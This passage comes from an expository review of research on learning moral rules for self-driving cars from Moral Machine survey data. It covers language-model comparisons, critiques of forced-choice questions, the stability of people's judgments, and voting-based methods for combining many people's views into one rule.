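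The transformer's 77.1% can't be compared directly with the 2020 rule set's accuracy because the two studies used different data. Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million responses from people who had also filled in the survey's questionnaire, while Agrawal and colleagues used only dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Either set may contain more easy dilemmas than the other. The 80.4% ceiling also doesn't apply to the transformer, because its 1.7 million test dilemmas each appear to occur only once in the data. A lookup table would score 100% on them just by storing the one response to each, so its score wouldn't show how predictable the judgments are.

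To see how the network treats each character, Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much a character's presence changes a side's chance of being spared, holding the sizes of the groups constant:

| Character | Change in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
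| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Elderly woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

In the survey, 67% spared an elderly woman over a cat even when she was crossing on red and the cat on green, although she ranks below the cat in the table. The effects in the table are averages over artificial groups, many of which presumably mix several kinds of character. The preference for humans is strongest when one side is all human and the other all animal, so averaging over mixed groups may hide most of it.

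Goel and colleagues also tried to locate the part of the network that computes this ranking. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Set characters against each other in pairs to work out the value the network gives each one, with a man counting as 1.
2. Add up these values on each side of real dilemmas, and label each dilemma with the side that has the higher total.
3. Search one layer for a small group of units whose activity reveals the label.
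4. Switch those units off and check how often the network's choices still match the labels.

The search picked out 45 of the 256 units in part of the second layer. A simple classifier could correctly predict the label from their activity about 95% of the time. The fourth step is important because the rest of a network may not use information present in one part of it. Switching the units off lowered agreement with the labels from 92.1% to 90.8%, reported in the paper as a drop of 1.2 points.

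Always choosing the more common label would be right 77.7% of the time. The network beats that baseline by 14.4 points, and switching off the circuit's 45 units removed about 8% of that margin. Switching off 45 random units had almost no effect, which suggests that the circuit does contribute. But either most of the computation happens elsewhere, or other units can do the same job. The labels come from the network's own values, not from human choices, so the test doesn't measure how much the circuit helps to predict them.

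A plain sum of character values, with no terms for combinations, matches the neural network's prediction in 92.1% of dilemmas. This is further evidence that a weighted score captures most of what a neural network can learn from the survey.

According to Goel and colleagues, the bias against criminals arises mainly in one attention head of the first layer, and developers could correct it there. They infer the location from a correlation between attention and biased decisions, and they did not try the correction. With an explicit rule, a critic can set the rule's terms for criminals to zero and work out exactly which predictions change.

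### Language models and the survey's averages

If a Moral Machine dilemma is described in words, a large language model can answer it without training on the survey's answers. Researchers have mostly tested these models by calculating each model's nine AMCEs and comparing them with the human ones.

An early test, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but tended to be more uncompromising than people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the comparison to 52 models from 2023 and 2024, giving each between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas. GPT-4's average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for both species and number were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6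 for people. Some models reversed human preferences. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured passengers over pedestrians and large people over fit ones.

Newer model versions did not reliably match human judgments more closely. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an AMCE of −0.7, while a later version favoured pedestrians, at 0.7. People also favour pedestrians, but only at 0.1.

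Larger models do tend to be closer. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas, and those with extended reasoning answered 5,000. The distance between a model and people is

*D* = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²),

and it falls with the number of parameters *S* roughly as *S*^−0.10. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explains about half of the variation between models.

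On the study's fitted line, a model with a trillion parameters is about 0.71 away from people. If that distance is spread evenly over the nine factors, the gap on each is 0.24, or 12 percentage points in how often the model spares the favoured side. Extended reasoning helps small models most. The fitted coefficients imply that it brings a model with a billion parameters about 30% closer to people, but a model with 100 billion only about 9% closer. Nearly all the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

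Even a close match can depend on the prompt's wording. Kim and colleagues (2025) told language models to answer as people of different backgrounds. The models' decisions varied more across personas than human decisions do across the corresponding groups, and political personas had the largest effect.

### Why matching averages is a weaker test

A model can match all nine averages and still predict individual decisions badly. People's AMCE of about 0.6 for species means that they spare the humans about 80% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that opinion is split 80 to 20 in every such dilemma and that a model gives one answer per dilemma, with its exceptions falling at random:

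| Model's AMCE for species | How often it spares the humans | Gap from people's AMCE | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 0 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.3 | 77% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.4 | 80% |

The model whose average matches people's exactly is the worst at predicting their choices, because the 20% of cases where it makes exceptions are not the ones where people do. The model with the most extreme preferences has the average furthest from people's, but it predicts their choices as well as any model could. GPT-4's exaggerated preferences therefore count against it in these studies, but they don't show that it would predict respondents badly.

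Averages also don't show how features combine. Suppose people spare the younger group 90% of the time when everyone is female and 60% when everyone is male. If a model swaps these two figures, its AMCE for age is still correct, but its predictions are off by 30 percentage points in both kinds of dilemma. Researchers score the explicit rules on individual decisions, which is a harder test.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, give language models a test closer to this one. They asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer, using questions from 20 datasets. These include 500 Moral Machine dilemmas, each with at least 100 answers, and 15 questions based on the classic trolley cases. A model gets 0 if it does no better than spreading its estimate evenly over the options and 100 if it matches people exactly. If 80% of people spare the left side and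 the model estimates 70%, it is 10 points out where an even split would be 30 out, so it scores about 67. (The published scores divide by the average error of an even split over the whole dataset.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8 overall, and most models scored below 20. The models did worse on the Moral Machine dilemmas than on ordinary opinion surveys. Extra reasoning brought no clear benefit, although in the scaling study it had moved models closer to the human AMCEs. Nobody seems to have scored the explicit rules on the same 500 dilemmas, which would allow a direct comparison with the models.

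Language models have particular difficulty when people disagree. Hu and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions, which most developers do, improves the models' estimates where people largely agree but worsens them where opinion is divided. For a question with two options, the training helps when the majority is above about 76% and hurts when it is below. The lookup table's 80.4% suggests that the average majority in the Moral Machine isn't far above that threshold, so many of its dilemmas probably fall below it.

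The language model Centaur, which served as the reference network in some of the automated searches for rules, has a mixed record at predicting human judgments. According to *Centaur*, the model captured people's choices in the Moral Machine, which was not in its training data. But it scored only 8.5 on SimBench as a whole, better than the 1.2 of the untuned Llama model it was built on but worse than the 16.6 of the same model with ordinary instruction training.

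Language models' parameters don't provide a readable rule, but the models can explain their choices in words. These explanations are a poor guide to the rule behind an answer if the stated principle depends on when someone asks for it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 640 trolley problems that varied gender, age, social status and fitness. Models leaned towards duties and obligations when they reasoned before answering, but towards consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. Another language model sorted the reasons into types and agreed fairly well with human annotators, so misclassification alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

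### Dilemmas of a new kind

The held-out dilemmas in these studies differ from the training dilemmas only in their line-ups. Both use the same characters, signals and two lanes, so an accuracy of 76.8% is weak evidence of how well the rules would predict judgments in other emergencies.

Agrawal and colleagues could have run a modest test of this sort with the data they collected. They fitted their rules only to dilemmas between pedestrians, but each participant in their preregistered experiments also judged nine dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians. They did not analyse these answers, which must number more than 17,000. The answers could show whether the weights for a girl or an elderly man stay the same when that person is inside the car.

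Changing only the participants changes the results. A much higher percentage of people in the experiments than in the survey spared a criminal crossing on red rather than a dog, so predictions based on the survey would have been much too low for the experiment participants.

The rules do worse when a dilemma differs in its causal structure. The survey's weights predict 92% for both the switch and the footbridge, which is 11 points above the 42-country study's average for the switch and 41 points above its average for the footbridge. More answers of the same kind would not reduce the footbridge error.

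The predictions also become implausible for groups larger than five, the survey's maximum. If twenty men are on the main track instead of five, the same weights predict that fewer than three people in a million would refuse to divert the trolley. But many of those who won't kill one man to save five would surely still refuse if it would save twenty.

Language models can accept a dilemma of any kind, but their closeness to people on the Moral Machine may not carry over to other moral situations either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short descriptions of such situations. Within each developer's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers, the reverse of the trend in the scaling study. The two studies used different measures and human samples, but the contrast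 is a good reason not to treat the nine AMCEs as a general measure of agreement with people.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found that 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Almost all the evaluations presented cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. The paper argues that real situations also require noticing which facts matter, and by its count only one of the 69 tested this with raw information. Explicit rules depend even more on facts being selected beforehand, because before anyone can apply the 211 weights, someone has to decide that the figure in the road is a criminal, that the light is red and that nothing else about the scene counts.

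## Whether forced choices reveal what people think

The rules described so far are learned mostly from forced choices, in which a person has to pick one of two groups. A rule that predicts those choices well may still get people's views wrong, because the format limits what they can say.

### When people may choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray argue that the Moral Machine makes people look more willing to discriminate than they are. When respondents can only choose whether a car should kill the man or the woman, they can't answer that sex shouldn't matter.

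To test this, they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited to roughly match each country's population. They replaced the pictures of accidents with direct questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of the earlier survey's factors except species. About half the participants chose between two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

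When people had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but when equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% chose that. About 80% chose equal treatment when the question was about age, and it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Two follow-up studies used American online panels. In one, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Of 843 participants, 92.6% chose this for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In the other, 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first considered only structural features, such as how many people were in danger and whether it had to swerve. The second also considered age, sex and status. The first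 car was the choice of 89.9% of participants.

Participants were randomly assigned to two or three options, so the two groups are comparable. With two options, 87.7% saved women. With three, 97.9% wanted cars to treat the sexes equally, and only 2.1% wanted them to favour either sex. If the people who wanted equal treatment had no leaning, about half of those with two options would have saved women. So roughly 86% of people must want equal treatment and still pick women when they have to pick someone. They are only breaking a tie, but a forced-choice study would count their answer as a view about what cars should do.

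In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) object to the wording of the main study's options. The first two mention killing and the third doesn't, although it could equally be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When the follow-up study did mention killing, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Part of this large drop may come from the change of sample. However, support for treating the sexes equally fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%, so wording can't explain the main study's result for sex.

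Awad and colleagues also point out that Moral Machine respondents could have ignored any feature they thought irrelevant. If millions had ignored age, its effect would have been close to zero instead of 0.49. This is a fair point, but it assumes people treated each quick choice as a vote on policy.

Their best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the survey. After thirteen dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one per factor. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could set it to the middle for equal treatment. On this page, 585,531 users moved at least one slider. Their final settings leaned clearly towards humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. The middle was the most common setting for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. It was also the most common setting for social status, although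 the same users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters.

Each slider started at the software's estimate of that user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Anyone who left a slider alone therefore counted as confirming the estimate. Awad and colleagues also show the settings of only the users who moved a given slider. This is a better test, but the starting point may still have influenced how far people moved it.

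In both teams' data, equal treatment is the most common answer on sex, fitness and status when people can give it, so a learned weight for any of these three mostly describes how people break ties. The data differ on age: most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality, but the slider responses leaned towards the young. More forced choices can't resolve this difference, though a question with balanced wording and a neutral starting point might.

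### Priorities about a whole rule

Choosing equal treatment means choosing a policy, while answering a Moral Machine dilemma means deciding what happens in one accident. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Flanigan and Si, shows formally how much of a person's view about policies can be lost when they judge only single accidents. It describes a person's views as a set of weighted *priorities*, each of which ranks complete rules. A complete rule specifies what the car does in every dilemma it could face.

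Their example about sharing two goods between two people also works for cars. Suppose only two dilemmas ever occur, equally often. In the first, the car is heading for a man and can swerve into a woman. In the second, the man and the woman have swapped places. Someone who wants men and women spared equally often gives a score of 1 to any rule that spares one of each, and 0 to any rule that spares the same sex twice. A researcher asks this person whom the car should spare in the first dilemma:

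| Whom the car spares in the second dilemma | Score if it spares the man in the first | Score if it spares the woman in the first |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1 | 0 |
| The man | 0 | 1 |

The better answer depends on the second dilemma, which isn't part of the question. If the person gives equal weight to both possibilities for that dilemma, the two possibilities cancel out and the wish for equality doesn't affect the answer.

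Any weaker priority then decides the answer. Suppose the person puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on sparing women. The answers favor sparing the woman in both dilemmas, so fitting a standard choice model to them produces the rule that the car should always spare women. That rule scores only 0.10 by the person's own priorities, while a rule that spares one man and one woman scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. More answers wouldn't help, because when a priority cancels out completely, any weight on it short of 100% produces the same pattern of answers. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons therefore give no information about its weight. Weaker priorities seem to break ties in much the same way in Bigman and Gray's data.

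A priority that only partly cancels out can be even more misleading. Suppose someone faces two dilemmas, each between a man and a woman, and wants women to make up 55% of the people spared. They score a rule by minus the sum of the squared distances from the two target shares. Sparing one of each scores −0.005, always sparing women −0.405, and always sparing men −0.605. If the car spares the man in the other dilemma, sparing the woman in this one raises the score by 0.6. If the car spares the woman in the other dilemma, sparing the woman here lowers it by 0.4. On average, sparing the woman scores 0.1 higher, so the person chooses her in both dilemmas, and a model trained on those choices learns to always spare women.

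Flanigan and Si also prove that standard choice models, including the Bradley-Terry rule, lose nothing under two conditions:

- What each priority implies for one dilemma doesn't depend on what the car does in any other.
- People always lean one way or the other, so that any hesitation appears only as random noise in their answers.

Under these conditions, one score per outcome reproduces the person's answers, and the rule with the highest total score is also the best by the person's priorities. Saving the most lives meets the first condition, because three people outnumber two whatever the car does elsewhere.

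The weak point in the argument that equality cancels out is its assumption that a person answering one question treats every possibility for the rest of the rule alike. Someone might instead assume that the car normally stays on course and answer "stay" in both dilemmas, which spares one woman and one man. A model with a weight for swerving would learn this rule. So people can express a wish for equality through forced choices if they stick to a policy, but someone who only dislikes swerving would give the same answers.

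To solve this problem, Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities first, in words or through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They have not yet tried this on real participants. Turning a phrase such as "treat men and women equally" into a formula also requires judgment, because it could mean that equal numbers of men and women die, or that swapping the sexes never changes what the car does.

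### Conflict, indifference and the option not to decide

Even when every priority gives clear guidance about a dilemma, the priorities may pull in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si give the example of a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers. They contrast it with choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, where nothing much favours either option. A standard choice model uses only the difference between the two options, so it can't distinguish these cases. With illustrative numbers:

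| Choice | Evidence for the first option | Evidence for the second | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or a thousand strangers | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | conflict |
| Plastic bag or old sandwich | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | indifference |

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the total evidence for the two options falls below a threshold. The person is in conflict if the total reaches the threshold but the difference between the evidence for each option is too small a share of it.

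Such states seem to be common. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' twenty kidney interviews for hedging, going back and forth, and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one of these signs in 18 interviews, and in 8 of them the signs appeared in at least two of the three choices. One participant, torn between a parent who would gain ten years and a childless patient who would gain twenty, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

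To see what happens when undecided people have to answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates with five features each. Whenever the simulated people were undecided, they used one of three methods to pick an answer, and the learning program wrongly assumed that they were following the standard choice model. This table shows how much worse the learned rule's decisions were than the best ones, as a share of what was at stake:

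| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. As with the kidney models, a rule can produce good decisions in most cases and still misrepresent what people value.

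Letting people say that they couldn't decide made the estimated weights much more accurate. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that runs to 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though these simulated people followed the standard model exactly, and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. An answer of "I can't decide" narrows down the weights because it shows that the options are nearly balanced or barely matter. Asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent added almost nothing.

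These gains may be smaller with real people, who might say they can't decide just to save effort. The program also picked the most informative question each time, whereas the Moral Machine generates its dilemmas at random. Even so, the program needed about 25 questions to bring the error below 0.05, nearly twice as many as a Moral Machine session contains. A third button would still be easy to add, and it would show which dilemmas people can't resolve. But if someone has no settled answer about their mother and the thousand strangers, neither more data nor better questions will uncover one.

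### Whether people repeat their answers

Learning a rule from one session also means assuming that people would answer the same way next week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas and was 10% for the footbridge case. People who switched sides moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them weren't just wavering around the midpoint.

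In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between the patients in the same six pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout each time. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided participants. A pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so misplaced clicks probably explain little of the inconsistency.

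Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. They were about a third of those who passed the attention checks, and people who dropped out may be less consistent than those who stayed.

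Someone who gives their usual answer to a dilemma 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but any two of their answers to it will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). This inconsistency also limits how accurate a personal rule can be, because a rule that always gives the same verdict on that dilemma can't match more than 86% of the person's answers to it.

Keswani and colleagues measured how much inconsistency affects prediction by fitting neural networks to each person's choices. They compared the 147 people who were most consistent, both in repeating their answers and in weighing features across sessions, with the 153 who were least consistent in both. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less consistent group. For that group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed after training.

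More answers per person would average out random slips, but they wouldn't show which changes of answer are slips. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices would look the same either way. Researchers could learn more by showing people their contradictory answers and asking which one they stand by. If someone has changed their mind, a designer still has to decide whether to follow the latest view.

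None of these studies retested Moral Machine respondents. Individuals' inconsistent answers matter less for the survey's global averages, because across millions of responses they largely cancel out, though they do shrink the effects. In the survey's supplement, Awad and colleagues report very similar effects from the first dilemma of a session to the thirteenth, so the averages don't seem to change as people get used to the task.

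### Who answered the survey

About 70% of Moral Machine participants were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest that these are the people most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to use them. But pedestrians of every age will also encounter these cars.

Awad and colleagues used a questionnaire at the end of the survey to look for differences by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion among the 492,921 people who completed it. None of these reversed any of the nine preferences or changed the probability of a choice by as much as 0.1. For example, men's probability of sparing the female side was 0.06 lower than women's. Raising women's share of the sample from 30% to 50% would therefore change the average probability by only 0.2 × 0.06, or about 0.01.

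Awad and colleagues also reweighted the American answers to match census data. They sorted people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, then gave each person a weight equal to

the cell's share of the population / the cell's share of the respondents.

If a cell holds 2% of the population but only 0.5% of the respondents, each respondent in it counts four times. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these cover less than 4% of the population. Reweighting noticeably changed only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, and the five strongest effects kept their order.

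This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting assumes that people who seek out a website about fatal accidents think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who don't. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and they did not repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries in their analysis. Removing the bias would require recruiting a representative sample, since another forty million answers from volunteers would have the same bias, even if the questions were new.

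Bigman and Gray's main study comes close to doing that for two countries. Participants who had only two options favoured the same sides as the Moral Machine's volunteers, so the direction of the effects doesn't seem to depend on who visited the website. The sizes are less certain. Participants favoured women by 87.7% to 12.3%, a difference of 0.75, but the Moral Machine's effect of sex is below 0.49. The format could explain this, since a question about sex alone gives participants nothing else to base their choice on.

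### Certain deaths and possible ones

In the dilemmas that supplied the data, every death was certain. The website also had symbols for injuries and unknown outcomes, but only in a separate mode where users designed their own scenarios. Awad and colleagues note that in more common situations on real roads, harm is possible rather than certain, and the car has to divide the risk among the people around it.

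An obvious way to extend a weighted score is to multiply each person's weight by their probability of dying. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a weight of 1.291 for a girl and 0.692 for a man. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of killing a girl if it continues straight and a 15% chance of killing a man if it moves over. The expected loss is 0.129 for continuing straight and 0.104 for moving over, so the car moves over.

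The survey provides no evidence for that multiplication. Someone who weighs every risk in proportion to its probability and someone who ignores any risk below 20% would give identical answers when all the deaths are certain. In the example, though, the second person would see no reason to move over. More answers of the same kind can't distinguish these two people, because the survey never varies the probability of death, just as it never varies whether a victim's body stops the car.

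Better questions could reveal how people weigh risks. Gawronski and Ng describe dilemmas based on real events, including the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. Bringing him home for treatment could save his life but might start an outbreak. In one dilemma modelled on the case, a hospital director has to decide whether to let an infected student out of quarantine, at a "considerable risk" of spreading the virus. A risk like this is closer to what a driver faces than a certain death is. But the dilemma doesn't say how large the risk is. To learn how people compare a 1% chance of death with a 10% chance, researchers would have to state the probabilities and vary them.

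Even then, questions about single moments could miss part of what people care about. Suppose a car always leaves slightly more room beside trucks than beside cyclists. The difference in risk on any one trip may be too small for anyone to object to, but over millions of trips it moves deaths from one group to the other. Someone who wants the harm shared fairly cares about the effect of the whole rule, which they can't express when asked about one manoeuvre but could if asked how to divide a year's expected deaths between truck drivers and cyclists.

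## Combining many people's judgments into one rule for a machine

Even if researchers knew each person's judgment on every dilemma, people would still disagree, and a car can do only one thing. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that combines conflicting judgments into a single choice. The team included several of the Moral Machine's creators and used 18,254,285 of the survey's comparisons, made by 1,303,778 people.

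### Averaging a million sets of weights

The system has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a weighted score to each voter's answers separately.
3. Average the weights over all the voters.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, score every available option with the average weights and pick the highest.

The first three steps happen in advance, because a car with failed brakes has no time to evaluate a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve the fourth step for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't determine what it should do.

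Each score has 23 features: the twenty character counts, the total number of characters, whether the group is in the car, and whether it is crossing legally. Instead of using the logistic curve, the model adds normally distributed noise to the value of each option, so that

P(voter picks A over B) = Φ(value of A − value of B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 84%, compared with 73% under the logistic choice rule.

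### Why the voting rules agree

Voting is an alternative to averaging weights, but with three or more options, the winner can depend on the voting rule. Plurality counts only first places, while the Borda count gives points for every place on a ballot, so the two can produce different winners from the same ballots.

The Borda count can also reverse the order of two options when other options are removed, even if no voter changes their mind about those two. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, one ballot of each kind gives x 6 points and y 5. If u and v drop out, first place is worth 2 points, and y beats x by 3 points to 2.

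Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their model of noise, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that counts all voters equally and is monotonic and neutral will choose the option with the highest average value, alone or in a tie. A rule is *monotonic* if moving a winner up the ballots leaves it a winner and doesn't turn any loser into a winner. It is *neutral* if swapping two options on every ballot swaps their results. Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions.

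The proof compares that option, A, with any other option, B:

1. The noise is the same for both, so any ballot with A above B is at least as common as the same ballot with A and B swapped.
2. Suppose a rule accepts B but not A. Take the surplus ballots that favour A, and swap A and B on them. B moves up and A moves down, so B still wins and A still loses.
3. The new ballots are the old ones with A and B exchanged throughout. By neutrality, A should now win, which contradicts step 2.

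The proof is sound, but its ballots come from an imaginary population, not the actual voters. In that population, everyone has the average weights and people differ only through random noise. Real people can disagree in ways that no such population would. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on choice models, gives the example of three people who rank three options in the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever option a rule picks, a majority would prefer another.

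Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, show how much the results of voting rules depend on assumptions about voters' preferences. When voters can have any preferences, seven well-known rules sometimes accept one option and reject another, even though at least as many voters prefer the rejected option as prefer the accepted one. Under suitable assumptions about noise, many rules agree on the best option. Fioravanti and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the impossibility results of voting theory, but it works by ruling out the kind of disagreement that causes those results.

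### Three voters, one child and two adults

Averaging weights can differ from counting votes even with two options. Suppose a car can spare either one child or two adults, and three voters have these invented weights:

| Voter | Child | Adult | Child's lead over two adults | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | the child |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 | the adults |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | −1 | the adults |
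| Average weights | 2.33 | 1 | 0.33 | the child |

Two of the three voters would spare the adults, but a rule using the average weights would spare the child. If we allow for noise in each voter's answers, the child gets 44% of the votes on average. The theorem is about the imaginary population with the average weights, where the child would get 63%.

This may be reasonable, since Ana may care so much about the child that her view should outweigh the other two. Economists have long argued over whether a collective decision can account for how strongly each person cares. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule that uses only people's rankings of three or more options can't meet three modest conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options, and not letting one person dictate the result. John Harsanyi instead derived a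 weighted sum of people's utilities, which requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Averaging weights resembles Harsanyi's approach and requires the same comparison.

We can't tell from the survey's data whether Ana's weight of 5 means that she cares more about children or only that she answers more consistently. With about 14 answers per voter, the fitted weights can also grow without limit, so a voter's influence on the average may depend on where the computer stopped searching.

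*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns heart transplants, puts people's weights on a common scale before averaging them, by dividing each person's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. Ana's weights become 0.98 and 0.20, and the other two voters' become 0.71 and 0.71. The averages are then 0.80 for a child and 0.54 for an adult. Two adults together score 1.07, so the change of scale alone makes the rule save them instead of the child.

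If every voter's score ranks one option above another, the average of those scores does too. Fitting a single score to everyone's pooled answers doesn't guarantee this. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a single linear score, including one fitted by the Bradley-Terry rule, may violate unanimous or majority preferences.

### What the accuracy tests measured

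Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. Each dilemma had five options and ten features. The learned weights led to the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time after 100. With twenty features, the rate after 30 comparisons was only 74.6%.

Nobody knows the survey respondents' true weights, so the researchers tested only the averaging step on the survey data. They compared the average weights with a Borda count over ballots simulated from individual voters' models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

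Conflicts like the one between Ana and the other two voters therefore seem rare in this system. But the test compares two calculations that start from the same individual models. If 14 answers are too few to learn a voter's views, the calculations can agree and still misrepresent the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few, and suggest using information from the group to help estimate each voter's model, as Kim and colleagues do.

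Some of the same researchers applied the method with better data at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes on donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered about 100 questions. The models of these voters predicted roughly 90% of their comparisons. The voters also knew the work and would live with the results, unlike most people who judge illustrated crash dilemmas.

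### How much a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what averaging does to a minority. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another, and scale everyone's weights to the same length. Each group's weights then form an arrow, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more dilemmas the groups disagree about. The average arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's. The share of disputes that the minority wins is

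angle between the majority's arrow and the average / angle between the two groups' arrows.

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. Averaging still gives it more than a majority vote on each dilemma, which would give it nothing.

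The result changes if people can misreport their weights. A minority could exaggerate to pull the average towards its own view, but the majority can always report weights that cancel the exaggeration. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Such tactics require people to know the sizes of the groups and what the average is likely to be. Few Moral Machine respondents probably answered strategically, but people would have a reason to in an official consultation on programming cars.

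The alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group setting the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their weights settles exactly 30% of disputes in the minority's favor on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have called such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance. A single draw for all cars would let one person's weights decide every dilemma, whereas a new draw for each accident would divide the disputes roughly in proportion to the groups' sizes.

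### Three clusters of countries

Some of the disagreement in the survey is regional. Awad and colleagues (2018) grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their AMCEs were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and some territories with French links.

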